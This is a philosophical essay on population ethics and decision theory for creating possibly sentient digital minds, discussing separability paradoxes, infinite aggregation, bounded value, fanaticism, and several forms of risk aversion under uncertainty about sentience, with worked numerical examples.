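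The proof combines Anteriority with stochastic dominance, transitivity and impartiality about who exists at which level of welfare. Goodsell also assumes that for some population and some level of welfare, adding two people at that level makes the outcome better or worse. This is hard to deny for terrible lives. In a slightly simplified version of the case he uses to illustrate the conflict, God tosses a coin until it lands tails, then presses either a red button or a blue one at random. The blue button will create 2ⁿ people on Saturn, where n is the number of tosses. You must choose whether the red or the blue button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. The blue button will create the people on Saturn whichever you choose, and everyone created would have the same welfare.

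If you choose red, God will create people on exactly one planet. If you choose blue, God will create people on both planets or on neither.

| People created | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if you choose red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Probability if you choose blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

Each possible Jovian has the same probability of existing whichever button you choose, because they exist if God presses the button you chose and the coin tosses go on long enough. Your choice makes no difference to the Saturnians. Anteriority therefore implies that the two choices are equally good. But the only difference between them is that red gives a half chance of two people where blue gives a half chance of nobody, so red stochastically dominates blue if those people's lives would improve the outcome, and blue stochastically dominates red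 if their lives would make it worse.

Goodsell concludes that Anteriority is false. For a batch of copies of fixed size, the expected total is the same whether their fates are linked or independent. But in Goodsell's case, linking the fates of two populations makes the prospect better or worse even though each individual's chances stay the same, so the result also bears on copies that share a fate. Goodsell adds that the result makes Parfit's Egyptology objection to averaging less decisive, because what someone on Saturn has arranged affects what you should do on Jupiter.

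The proof requires infinitely many possible people, although only finitely many exist in any outcome. Goodsell therefore considers limiting Anteriority to prospects in which only finitely many people have any chance of existing. This version is consistent with his other axioms, but it conflicts with the total view if a single life can have any amount of welfare. Suppose Ann and Bob are certain to exist. In the first prospect, each gets 2ⁿ units of welfare, where n is the toss on which a coin first lands heads. In the second, one of them, chosen by a separate coin toss, gets twice that amount, and the other gets 2 units.

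| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total if both get the same | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | … |
| Total if one gets double and the other gets 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 | … |

In both prospects, each mind has a 1/2 chance of 2 units of welfare, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. But the total is always 2 units higher in the second prospect. An upper limit on the number of digital minds would therefore not be enough to save the principle. There would also have to be an upper limit on each mind's welfare, and Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to doubt that there is one.

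### Adding a distant galaxy

In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) proves a similar result about separability. In his version, one prospect is better than another exactly when it is still better after we add the same distant prospect to both. He combines this with stochastic dominance and Compensation, the principle that a large enough improvement far away can make up for any loss nearby, and the reverse. Any impartial view satisfies Compensation, since we could always replace people here with equally happy people there.

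Let W be the St. Petersburg game from the start of this section. Let X and Y be slightly worse games with the same probabilities and one mind fewer in each outcome, so that they yield 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. By stochastic dominance, W is better than either. If we play one game here and another in a distant galaxy, separability implies that W in both places is better than X here and Y there. But suppose X and Y depend on W's coin tosses together with a bonus coin:

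| | Bonus heads, toss 1 | Bonus heads, toss 2 | Bonus heads, toss 3 | Bonus tails, toss 1 | Bonus tails, toss 2 | Bonus tails, toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W in both places | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The bonus coin gives X a 1/2 chance of one mind, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven, as required. Yet however the coins land, X and Y together produce exactly as many minds as W in both galaxies, so they can't be worse. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane first proved a result of this kind in 2009, and Goodsell brought it into population ethics. The proof needs only good lives at a single level, but it assumes that there is no upper limit on their number and that the results in the two galaxies depend on the same coins.

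Seidenfeld and his colleagues would give up part of stochastic dominance, the principle that prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good. Russell finds this untenable here because it would mean that a game producing one mind fewer than W could be better or worse depending on which fair coins decide the result. Statewise dominance alone doesn't rule that out, but it is hard to see why the choice of coins would matter morally.

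### Infinite populations

The number of existing minds might also be infinite, since physicists take seriously the possibility that space is infinite. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) describes a hotel with infinitely many guests, divided into a Red Team and a Blue Team. Each team has an infinite series of groups, with 2 guests in the first, 16 in the second, 512 in the third, and 2^(n²) in the nth. The hotel can hand out cakes in two ways, both of which depend on when a coin first lands heads.

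In the first game, another coin picks a team, and if the first heads comes on flip n, everyone in that team's nth group gets a cake. In the second game, nobody gets a cake if the first flip lands heads, and if the first heads comes on flip n + 1, everyone in the nth group of both teams gets a cake.

| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes if one team wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 | … |
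| Cakes if both teams can win | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | … |

A guest in the second group has a 1/8 chance of a cake in both games. In the first game, she needs her team to win and the first heads to come on the second flip. In the second game, she only needs the first heads to come on the third flip. The same reasoning applies to every group, so the two games are equally good for everyone and, by ex ante Pareto, equally good overall, even though the first game is certain to give out more cakes.

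Hong and Russell turn this into a theorem that assumes neither expected value nor addition. Besides ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance, it uses two principles about trade-offs. According to Interpersonal Compensation, gains to some other finite group can more than make up for any loss to a finite group. According to Stochastic Compensation, a large enough good in one event is at least as good for a person as a given good in another event that is no more likely. The four principles are jointly inconsistent. Many prioritarians and risk-averse theorists accept both compensation principles, so the paradox is also a problem for critics of utilitarianism.

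Rounding small probabilities down to zero doesn't resolve the conflict between ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance. Suppose we ignore any chance of one in a million or less, and a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake. Each person's chance counts for nothing, so by ex ante Pareto the lottery is no better than giving out no cake. But somebody is certain to win, so by statewise dominance the lottery is better.

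A more radical kind of discounting ignores states that are too strange, such as very long runs of tails, even if it counts other states that are equally improbable. This avoids the contradiction by rejecting Stochastic Compensation. Hong and Russell imagine Namaan, a guest whose group is right at the cutoff. The second game gives him a cake only after one more tails, a state the theory ignores. If the hotel doubled his chance in that game and offered him a hundred cakes, the theory would still rank it lower for him than the original chance of one cake in the first game.

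Rejecting Interpersonal Compensation is no easier. One way to do so, common among economists, is to give people's welfare less and less weight the further in the future they live, so that even infinitely many people have a finite total weight. But then some people matter far more than others. Another is to deny that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, but this view gives almost no guidance on practical decisions. Hong and Russell point out that it implies that saving a drowning child does not make the world better if the rescuer's shoes get muddy.

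The remaining option is to reject ex ante Pareto, since they regard giving up statewise dominance as changing the subject. One could hold that only the overall distribution of experiences matters, not which individual has which. This would imply that reducing everyone's risk of harm can sometimes make things worse. This view is easier to accept for identical copies than for people, because it is unclear what would make a copy in one state the same individual as a copy in another.

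### Bounded value

Expected values are always finite if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. The limit need not apply to the number of minds. Instead, extra minds can add less and less value. Suppose an outcome with total welfare T has a value of T/(|T| + 10,000), which always lies between −1 and 1. The batch case then depends on how well people elsewhere are doing:

| Total welfare in a distant galaxy | Value of creating none | Expected value of creating the batch |
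|---|---|---|
| −10,000 | −0.5 | about −0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Creating the batch is better if the distant galaxy is empty or miserable and worse if it is happy, even though the batch has no effect there. This violates separability in much the same way as averaging does, and being completely certain about the distant galaxy doesn't remove the violation.

Russell describes another bounded view that keeps separability. It calculates a bounded value for each region and adds the results, so what happens in one region never affects comparisons in another. But this gives up Compensation. If we apply the same formula to each of two regions, 1,000 copies at +10 have a value of 0.5 when they are all in one region and about 0.67 when they are split evenly between the two. Moving copies between regions therefore changes the value of the outcome even if no copy's welfare changes.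 A comment on the forum post *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* makes the general point that a bounded view can be rational but must give up either impartiality or both separability and Anteriority. A utilitarian who adopts a bounded view therefore loses many of the arguments that made utilitarianism attractive.

Under some formulas, a distant population whose welfare is known doesn't affect the choice, but these formulas must be unbounded on one side. One example is 1 − 2^(−T/1,000), which stays below 1 however good the outcome but falls without limit as outcomes get worse. In the batch case, it gives about +1 for the good lives and −1,023 for the bad ones, so the expected value of creation is about −204. With a 0.3 chance of good lives, creation would be better than creating none only if the chance of bad lives were below about 3 in 10,000.

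Russell proves that if a ranking ignores a known distant population, obeys Savage's finite principle, and meets a few further conditions, it must imply fanaticism, negative fanaticism, or both. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of some enormous good is better than any certain good, and negative fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of some enormous evil is worse than any certain loss. For digital minds, negative fanaticism could mean that no amount of testing is ever enough, because a large enough batch could always be bad enough to make even a small remaining risk unacceptable.

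According to Southan's summary of another paper by Tarsney, someone who refuses ever to be moved by tiny chances always prefers improving every outcome to shifting a little probability to an astronomically better one. If there is no best or worst outcome, a series of such choices can leave them with a prospect they rank below the one they started with.

### Limiting the principles or extending expected value

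Russell's proof against separability uses only prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes. If we apply separability only to prospects with finitely many, it is consistent with stochastic dominance and Compensation. These three principles together still imply fanaticism, by an argument Russell adapts from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas.

Suppose there is a 0.99 chance that a distant galaxy contains 1,000 happy minds. A developer can choose to create a million happy minds here if the galaxy contains those minds, or 1,000 happy minds here if it does not. The first option is clearly better, since it gives a much higher chance of many more minds. When the distant galaxy is included, the first option gives a 0.99 chance of 1,001,000 minds, and the second gives 1,000 minds for certain. By separability, the first is still better. Similar reasoning supports giving up another hundredth of the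 remaining probability for a still larger population. After a thousand such steps, the developer has exchanged a certainty of 1,000 happy minds for about a 1 in 23,000 chance of an enormous number, although each step seemed to be an improvement.

The restriction also needs its own justification. Russell asks why distant people should be irrelevant when a prospect has finitely many possible outcomes but not when it has infinitely many. The idea that unaffected people don't matter applies equally to both. Goodsell sees the same difficulty for restricted Anteriority, though he thinks finding a separate reason for it is not hopeless. One can also reply that a principle which works in all finite cases is still a useful guide, even if its motivation was too general. This seems reasonable for most decisions, but a principle defended this way gives weaker support to a theory meant to cover every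 case.

*Extending expected value.* Another approach keeps the unbounded total and compares options even when their expected totals are infinite. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, from 2008, takes the difference between two options in each state and finds the expected value of that difference. If a game produces exactly one mind fewer than W in every state, the expected difference is 1, so W is better. But the theory can't compare W with X, which produces fewer minds than W when the bonus coin lands heads and more when it lands tails. The expected gains and losses are both infinite, so the expected difference is undefined. We could fill this gap by treating games with the same probabilities as equally good, but Russell's proof shows that separability would then fail.

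Russell still regards the expected total view as consistent, but describes it as "radically incomplete" in infinite cases. He cites a proof by Luc Lauwers that if values are unbounded, nobody could write down a complete ranking of prospects that satisfies an independence axiom. Russell and Isaacs showed that assigning infinite values to prospects doesn't help with the St. Petersburg game. It also creates a problem for stochastic dominance, because the usual definition, Russell argues in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, gives wrong answers when some values are infinite or incomparable.

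In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes ranking prospects only by stochastic dominance. He argues that if we are uncertain enough about the rest of the world, this recovers most of the plausible advice of expected value while avoiding the St. Petersburg paradox. In the batch case, neither creating the batch nor declining to create it is dominant when the batch is considered alone. This can change if everyone else's total welfare is uncertain and independent of how the batch turns out. For any target for the overall total, creating a good batch (probability 0.3) reaches the target if everyone else's total falls short by up to 10,000. Creating a bad batch (probability 0.2) misses it if everyone else's total would have reached it with less than 10,000 to spare. If the second range is never more than 1.5 times as likely as the first, creating the batch is at least as likely to reach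 each target as not creating it, and can then be dominant.

But independence is doubtful for digital minds, because if the copies would suffer, similar programs elsewhere probably would too. Tarsney's approach also leaves many prospects incomparable. As Russell notes, it implies only that a fanatical gamble isn't better than a safe option, not that it's worse, and it violates separability.

### Whether the number of minds has an upper bound

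One might try to avoid this conflict by appealing to physics. A finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, and our actions may be able to affect only a finite region before usable energy runs out. If so, both the number of possible digital minds and their total welfare have an upper limit. Expected totals would then be finite, and none of the prospects in these proofs could arise.

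This reply requires complete certainty about the limit. Whatever limit someone proposes, it seems dogmatic to give zero probability to one that is higher by one. Current physics could be wrong about how long the universe will support life, and there may be a way to create new universes that could contain more minds.

However, the expected number of minds can be finite even if we can't be certain that their number has a limit. Suppose each doubling of the population is only a quarter as likely as the one before. If the probability of 2ⁿ minds is 3/4ⁿ, the expected number is 3, even though there is no largest possible population. A St. Petersburg game arises only if the probabilities fall no faster than the numbers grow. Nobody has good evidence about how quickly the probabilities fall for populations far beyond what current physics allows.

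Someone could answer that we should give at least a tiny probability to facing a St. Petersburg game. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a prospect with an infinite expected total still has an infinite expected total. Avoiding this requires giving every such game zero probability, which is again a claim to certainty.

This matters less for the batch case, because creating the batch never changes total welfare by more than 10,000. Its expected effect is still +1,000 even if the expected welfare of the rest of the universe is infinite or undefined. A decision that might start an unlimited expansion of digital minds is different, because its own effects may have no upper bound.

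A physical limit would not fully answer the theorems either. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defended Harsanyi's argument by saying that ethics can consider merely possible cases. Someone who relies on such cases to support adding up welfare can't dismiss Goodsell's planets or Russell's distant galaxy just because no actual developer could build enough computers.

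## Risk aversion when sentience is uncertain, 2013 to 2026

A developer deciding whether to create a single batch of 1,000 copies faces none of these infinite gambles, but she may still hesitate. The expected total is +1,000, yet there is a 0.2 chance that she will make a thousand beings miserable, and she may want to give that outcome more weight than its probability. Expected value weights outcomes only by their probability, but risk-weighted expected utility, a rule the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed in 2013, allows her to give worse outcomes extra weight.

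### Weighting the probabilities

Buchak builds up a prospect's value step by step from the worst possible result, as in the earlier calculation of expected value, but passes each probability through a function r. If the possible values, from worst to best, are x₁ to xₙ, and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least xᵢ, the prospect is worth

x₁ + r(p₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃)(x₃ − x₂) + … + r(pₙ)(xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

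The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) is just p, the formula gives the expected value. If r(p) is lower than p, the chance of doing better than the worst case gets less weight. Buchak's working example is r(p) = p², which makes the batch case worth

−10,000 + 0.8² × 10,000 + 0.3² × 10,000 = −2,700.

Squaring has a simple interpretation. It gives a prospect the expected value of the worse of two independent plays. The worse of two plays of the batch case is good with probability 0.09 and bad with probability 0.36. If the copies' fates are independent, the total is nearly always close to 1,000, and the worse of two plays is only about 125 lower on average. The rule therefore separates cases that expected value treats alike:

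| What the copies share | Expected total | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| One fate for all 1,000 | +1,000 | −2,700 |
| One fate within each of ten groups | +1,000 | about −240 |
| Only whether they are welfare subjects | +1,000 | about +456 |
| Nothing | +1,000 | about +875 |

Mild risk aversion is enough to reject the shared batch. With an exponent of 1.2 instead of 2, creating the batch and creating none have almost exactly the same value. With an exponent of 2, and the chance of good lives still at 0.3, the chance of bad lives would have to fall from 0.2 to below about 0.046 for creation to rank higher.

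Under risk aversion, doubt about sentience can also change the verdict, whereas on the critical-level view with expected value it only reduced the stakes. Suppose a better design gives each copy a 0.8 chance of a good life if it is a welfare subject, and all copies again share the same fate. With squared probabilities, the batch is worth +2,800 if the copies are certain to be welfare subjects, but −300 if there is only a 0.5 chance that they are. Creation ranks higher only when that chance is above about 0.59. Doubt makes the good outcome less likely, and squaring reduces its weight sharply, while the bad outcome still gets more weight than its probability. A cautious developer could thus accept a program she is sure is sentient and reject one that is only likely to be, even if both would have the same chance of a good life if sentient.

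### What the rule keeps and what it gives up

Because r is increasing, the rule respects stochastic dominance over total welfare, as expected value does. But it breaks Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose one design would certainly yield a total of 3,000, and a riskier one has an even chance of yielding 10,000 or 0. If r squares probabilities, the safe design is worth 3,000 and the risky one 2,500. Now suppose the developer's design runs only if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, another laboratory runs a program that yields 10,000, whichever design she chose.

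| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the safe design | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| Plan the risky design | 10,000 | 10,000 or 0, equally likely | 5,625 |

The two plans are equally good if the coin lands heads, and the safe design is better if it lands tails, but the developer ranks the risky plan higher before the toss. If the coin lands tails, she will want to switch to the safe design. She would give up 800 units of welfare in every state to be held to the risky plan, since 5,625 − 800 is still more than 4,750. A risk-averse person can reply that an even chance of getting nothing is frightening by itself, but less so as a small part of a larger gamble. That explains her preference, but she still has to give up welfare to prevent her later self from switching.

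The rule can also violate ex ante Pareto. If the good lives in the shared batch are worth +11 instead of +10, each copy has the same chance of existing as in the independent batch, and a better prospect if it exists. But the rule assigns −2,610 to the improved shared batch and +875 to the independent one.

The failure can occur even when the person affected is certain to exist, as Bob is in the earlier case of Ann and Bob. Option G was stochastically better than F for Bob, and the choice made no difference to Ann. The totals are 2 and 7 under F and 10 and 1 under G, so with squared probabilities both options come to 3.25, and with any exponent above 2 the rule ranks F higher. The rule therefore violates the restricted individual dominance axiom from which Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber derived addition. Egalitarians wanted to reject principles of this kind to avoid outcomes in which some people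 do well and others badly. Risk aversion about the total can instead favor such outcomes, as with the independent batch, where about 200 copies almost certainly suffer while about 300 flourish.

### Aversion to making no difference

Buchak's rule concerns how the world turns out, but many charity donors seem averse to a different risk, that their own gift will achieve nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities, each with a 50 percent chance of doing no good. Splitting the money might cut the chance of achieving nothing to 25 percent, but giving everything to the slightly better charity has the higher expected value. The donor is risk-averse about the difference he makes, meaning how much better the outcome is than if he had done nothing. Someone averse to bad states of the whole world has no such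 reason to split.

This attitude can violate stochastic dominance. Here is an illustration with two equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World if the agent does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World if the agent acts | 0 | 11 |
| Difference made by acting | −10 | +11 |

The world has an even chance of ending up at 0 or 10 if the agent does nothing, and at 0 or 11 if she acts, so acting stochastically dominates. But an agent who looks at the difference she makes and counts losses double will refuse to act, because she counts the possible loss of 10 as −20 and the possible gain as +11, which average −4.5. Buchak's rule, applied to the value of the world instead of the difference, favors acting, with 2.75 for acting and 2.5 for doing nothing.

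Greaves and colleagues use an example in which nobody does any harm. Doing nothing again leaves the world at 10 or 0. Act A leaves it at 20 or 10, so it adds 10 for certain. Act B leaves it at 10 or slightly more than 20, so it adds nothing or slightly more than 20. Anyone averse to risk in the difference they make will choose A if the excess over 20 is small enough, although B stochastically dominates A. This risk aversion is still consistent with statewise dominance, because in any state the option with the better outcome also makes the bigger difference.

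The attitude can also lead to worse outcomes when several people share it. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe intervention, which saves two lives but causes a slight harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky intervention, exactly one of them will succeed. Each considers only his own contribution and chooses the safe intervention, so together they save four lives and cause two slight harms. Had both chosen the risky intervention, they would have been certain to save four lives and would have caused no harm. Two developers would be in the same position if one had a design that produced good lives only under one theory of consciousness, the other had a design that did so only under a rival theory, and exactly one of the theories had to be true.

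Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, since a benevolent person wants the world to be better and doesn't mind who improves it. They suggest that the real motive may be a wish for a meaningful life, but they don't call that motive wrong.

A defender might instead try to repair the view. *Better difference-making views* proposes, among other changes, sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which state produces which outcome. In the table above, doing nothing sorts to 0 and 10, and acting sorts to 0 and 11. The differences are then 0 and +1, so the agent acts. But "the difference I made" then no longer means the gap between what happened and what would otherwise have happened, and that meaning made the view attractive.

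### Counting harms double

The double weight on losses comes from medicine, where some statisticians and economists express the maxim "first do no harm" by counting a patient whom a treatment kills more heavily than one it saves. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, apply this to a choice between two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the first gun is the status quo and the results are independent, switching has a 6/42 chance of saving your life and a 5/42 chance of killing you. Counting deaths double raises the 5/42 to 10/42, so under this weighting you should keep the more dangerous gun.

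They can keep the double weight and avoid this result by averaging over chance first. Your probability of survival is 5/6 with one gun and 6/7 with the other, so switching brings a small gain and no loss. In the case with worlds at 10, 0 and 11, an agent who averages first likewise compares 5 with 5.5, and acts.

But Gelman and Mikhaeil don't think we should always average first. Suppose the standard antidote for a snakebite fails in the one-sixth of people who carry a certain gene, and a new one fails in the one-seventh who carry a different gene. Switching saves more people, but particular people die whom the old antidote would have saved. They think someone might reasonably keep the extra weight on harm in this case.

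It is hard to say whether the batch case calls for averaging. Counting bad lives double gives 0.3 × 10,000 − 2 × 0.2 × 10,000, or −1,000, while averaging first gives +1,000. Whether a program can suffer is as fixed a fact as a gene, which favors keeping the double weight. But the extra weight in the snakebite case protects particular patients who would otherwise have lived, whereas no copy would have been better off under the status quo. Gelman and Mikhaeil allow averaging in some cases where the facts are fixed but effectively random, such as a company that will lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6. For them, the choice depends on why one wanted the asymmetry. A developer who counts bad lives double because she thinks suffering matters more than happiness has no reason to average first.

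### Three attitudes toward doubtful minds

Researchers have mostly studied these attitudes for animals that already exist. Clatterbuck and Fischer published *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* on the subject in the journal *Ethics* in 2024. Hayley Clatterbuck had built a model of it for Rethink Priorities in 2023, starting from Sebo's argument that very numerous beings can take priority over humans even if each is unlikely to be sentient. She finds it arbitrary to avoid this conclusion by giving human welfare extra weight, so she asks whether risk aversion could avoid it instead.

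She distinguishes aversion to the worst outcomes, aversion to making no difference, and aversion to ambiguous probabilities. The model compares three programs of similar cost, with invented figures:

| Program | Number helped | Welfare of each, before and after | Probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 100 million | −0.01 to 0 | 0.1 |
| Chickens | 1 million | −1 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Humans | 1,000 | 10 to 50 | 1 |

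The model assumes that chickens are sentient if shrimp are. This leaves three possible states: all three species are sentient (probability 0.1), only humans and chickens are (0.8), or only humans are (0.1). Clatterbuck models aversion to the worst outcomes using Buchak's rule with squared probabilities. She models aversion to making no difference by applying the same formula to the gap between the outcome and what would have happened otherwise.

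| Option | Expected value | Averse to worst outcomes | Averse to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | −1,170,000 | 0 |
| Help shrimp | −890,000 | −980,000 | 10,000 |
| Help chickens | 810,000 | 650,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Help humans | −950,000 | −1,130,000 | 40,000 |

(Two of the published figures, −1,279,900 for doing nothing and 810,000 for chickens in the last column, don't follow from squaring. The table has the values that do, and the rankings are the same.)

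Chickens come first in every column, because they are numerous and probably sentient. The order of shrimp and humans depends on the attitude to risk. Helping the shrimp has a higher expected value than helping the humans. Aversion to the worst outcomes widens the gap, because in the worst state enormous numbers of shrimp are suffering. Aversion to making no difference reverses the order, because money spent on shrimp has a 0.9 chance of achieving nothing.

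That reversal depends heavily on the 0.1 probability of shrimp sentience, which Clatterbuck chose to be unfavorable to shrimp. Helping shrimp and helping humans rank equally at a probability of 0.04 under expected value, and at 0.2 under the squared difference-making rule. Rethink Priorities' own rough estimate for shrimp had a mean of about 0.43, and at that probability even someone averse to making no difference would help the shrimp first.

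Spreading the money across species can also weaken the reversal. Suppose a donor supports five invertebrate species, each with a 0.1 chance of being sentient. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one species is sentient is about 0.41. If a single fact about invertebrate nervous systems determines sentience for all five, the chance stays at 0.1.

Clatterbuck also answers the charge that this attitude is really about oneself. We might object if a wealthy philanthropist moved millions from malnourished children to insects that she thought had a 0.01 chance of being sentient, even though our own lives wouldn't be affected. On this defense, it matters in itself how many possible futures an act improves, as well as how good they are. This is a fair reply about motive, but the attitude can still violate stochastic dominance, regardless of who holds it or why.

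A probability is more *ambiguous* the less well the evidence supports it. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and another knows nothing about the coin. Both may put the chance of heads at 0.5, but the second may still refuse a bet that the first accepts. Probabilities of sentience are much better supported for humans than for shrimp, so someone averse to ambiguity would help humans or pay for research on sentience. Clatterbuck gives no formula for this attitude. One standard model, which Greaves and colleagues use, calculates expected value under every probability consistent with the evidence, then takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest results. More cautious people give the lowest more weight.

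### When the choice is whether to create

Clatterbuck suggests extending her work to digital minds, which she expects to be even more numerous than the animals and even harder to assess. The extension is simple for digital minds that already exist, since they would take the place of the shrimp. It isn't simple for decisions about creating digital minds, because a batch that nobody runs contains no suffering in any state, whereas shrimp that nobody helps may go on suffering.

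| Averse to | Helping existing minds that may not be sentient | Creating minds that may not be sentient |
|---|---|---|
| The worst outcomes | Help them | Don't create them |
| Making no difference | Help others whose sentience is surer | Don't create them |
| Ambiguous probabilities | Help others, or do research | Don't create them, or do research first |

Aversion to the worst outcomes favors acting in case shrimp are suffering, but it favors not creating the copies in case they would suffer. When the alternative to creating the batch is zero in every state, the difference the developer makes is just the welfare of the copies. Aversion to making no difference then gives the same figure as aversion to the worst outcomes, −2,700, so the two attitudes don't conflict as they do over shrimp and humans. Here, aversion to making no difference is a reason to be more careful about minds that may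 not be sentient, although in the shrimp case it was a reason to pay less attention to them.

Ambiguity also counts against creation. Suppose the developer is sure that the copies have a 0.5 chance of being welfare subjects, but her evidence allows any chance of good lives from 0.1 to 0.5. The rest of the 0.5 is the chance of bad lives. The expected total could be anywhere from −3,000 to +5,000, while creating none is worth 0 whatever the probabilities. In the standard model, creation ranks below creating none once the lowest expected total gets more than 0.625 of the weight.

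This agreement holds only if the rest of the world doesn't vary with the facts about consciousness. Suppose another laboratory is already running 1,000 minds of a different design, whose lives are bad if the facts about consciousness would make this batch's lives good, and vice versa.

| | Batch would be good (0.3) | No welfare subjects (0.5) | Batch would be bad (0.2) | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
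| Create none: total | −10,000 | 0 | +10,000 | −4,700 |
| Create the batch: total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference made by creating | +10,000 | 0 | −10,000 | −2,700 |

A developer who is averse to bad states of the world should now create the batch, since it offsets the rival laboratory's risk. One who is averse to risk in her own contribution still values the batch at −2,700 and declines. The case is contrived, and similar programs in different laboratories would more likely do well or badly together. But it shows that a developer who has settled on how cautious to be still has to decide whether to apply that caution to the state of the world or to her own contribution.

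A guaranteed benefit to existing people could also make running the batch permissible. Under either kind of caution, that benefit would have to exceed 2,700 units, or 2.7 per copy. Under expected total welfare, running the batch would be permissible without any such benefit, even if it reduced existing people's welfare by up to 1,000 units.

### Whose caution

Calls for precaution about sentience often don't specify which form of risk aversion they rely on. In *The varieties of precaution* (2026), a commentary on the philosopher Jonathan Birch's proposals for proportionate precautions, Tomasz Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction among the competing forms, which have different implications for policy. He also thinks the priority on not overlooking sentience needs a justification suited to each domain, and that Birch's framework should explain more fully why its recommendations differ between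 cases.

The batch case supports him on the first two points. Overlooking sentience in a shrimp farm means failing to relieve suffering that exists anyway, whereas overlooking it in a program means causing suffering that need not exist. A regulator who required risk aversion without specifying which kind would leave developers free to choose the kind that suited them.

Even people who are averse to the same risks may differ in degree. An exponent of 1.1 favors creating the batch and an exponent of 2 rejects it, and nothing in Buchak's formula says whether to use the developer's exponent, the public's, or one the copies would endorse, if they could be asked. Greaves and colleagues show that mixing degrees can be costly. In their example, Hong is risk-averse about lives saved and Liu is risk-neutral. Each can choose A or B, and a fair coin settles the rest. With 1 put in for the small amounts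 they leave unspecified:

| Lives saved (heads, tails) | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50, 150 | 1, 201 |
| Hong chooses B | 98, 98 | 49, 149 |

Whatever the other does, B gives Hong a less risky total with little sacrifice, and gives Liu a slightly higher expected total. So both choose B, and however the coin lands, they save one fewer life than if both had chosen A, even though both wanted only to save lives. A cautious regulator and a bolder developer who each controlled part of a decision could end up in the same position.

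Rethink Priorities takes a more modest approach in its own work. It plans to calculate expected value alongside Buchak's rule and a rival rule that weights outcomes by their value instead of their rank. Comparing the results can identify options that do well by several rules, though the shared batch does not.

### The long run

There is a common argument that a moral decision-maker shouldn't be risk-averse at all. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao considers an official who can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take an even chance of saving everyone or no one. Many of us would save the 400. But if a hundred such officials faced independent outbreaks and all took the gamble, there would be less than a 3 percent chance that they would save fewer people in total than if they all played safe, so nearly everyone would want them to gamble.

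Zhao's series of decisions can consist of all the uncertain moral choices in a person's life, or all those that people face together, so nobody has to face the same decision twice. If the risks are independent and no single decision outweighs the rest, everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer always choosing the option with the higher expected value. This is because the expected total grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the typical spread around it grows only with the square root of that number.

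This still doesn't settle any single choice, since someone could prefer a bold policy for the whole series and yet choose the safe option today. Zhao replies that there is something irrational about wanting one's choices over a lifetime to follow a certain pattern and then departing from it each time, as if one couldn't see how the choices add up.

The argument also works under Buchak's rule. Suppose the developer can run several batches, each with its own design and an outcome independent of the others. With squared probabilities, a single batch has a value of −2,700, but a series of sixteen or more has a positive value. A developer who expects to make many such decisions should therefore create the first batch, even though she would reject it if it were the only one.

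Zhao notes that the argument requires the bets to be independent. Most people who would refuse one coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 would find a hundred separate tosses attractive. But if one toss settles all hundred bets, the result is either a $20,000 win or a $10,000 loss, and nobody who refused the small bet should accept the large one. Creating digital minds is much closer to the case where one toss settles everything. If one fact about consciousness determines how every batch turns out, sixteen batches are worth sixteen times −2,700, or −43,200, and adding more batches never helps. For the same reason, Zhao says, the argument doesn't extend to uncertainty about which moral theory is true.

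The argument might still succeed if it includes the developer's other decisions. Most of the moral risks a person faces have nothing to do with consciousness in software, and Zhao's series can include them all. Suppose the batch joins a hundred unrelated gambles that are each about as risky as it is. The batch then hardly increases the combined spread, and with squared probabilities it adds about +800 to the value of the series, close to the batch's expected total of +1,000. The case against risk aversion is therefore still fairly strong for a single small batch.

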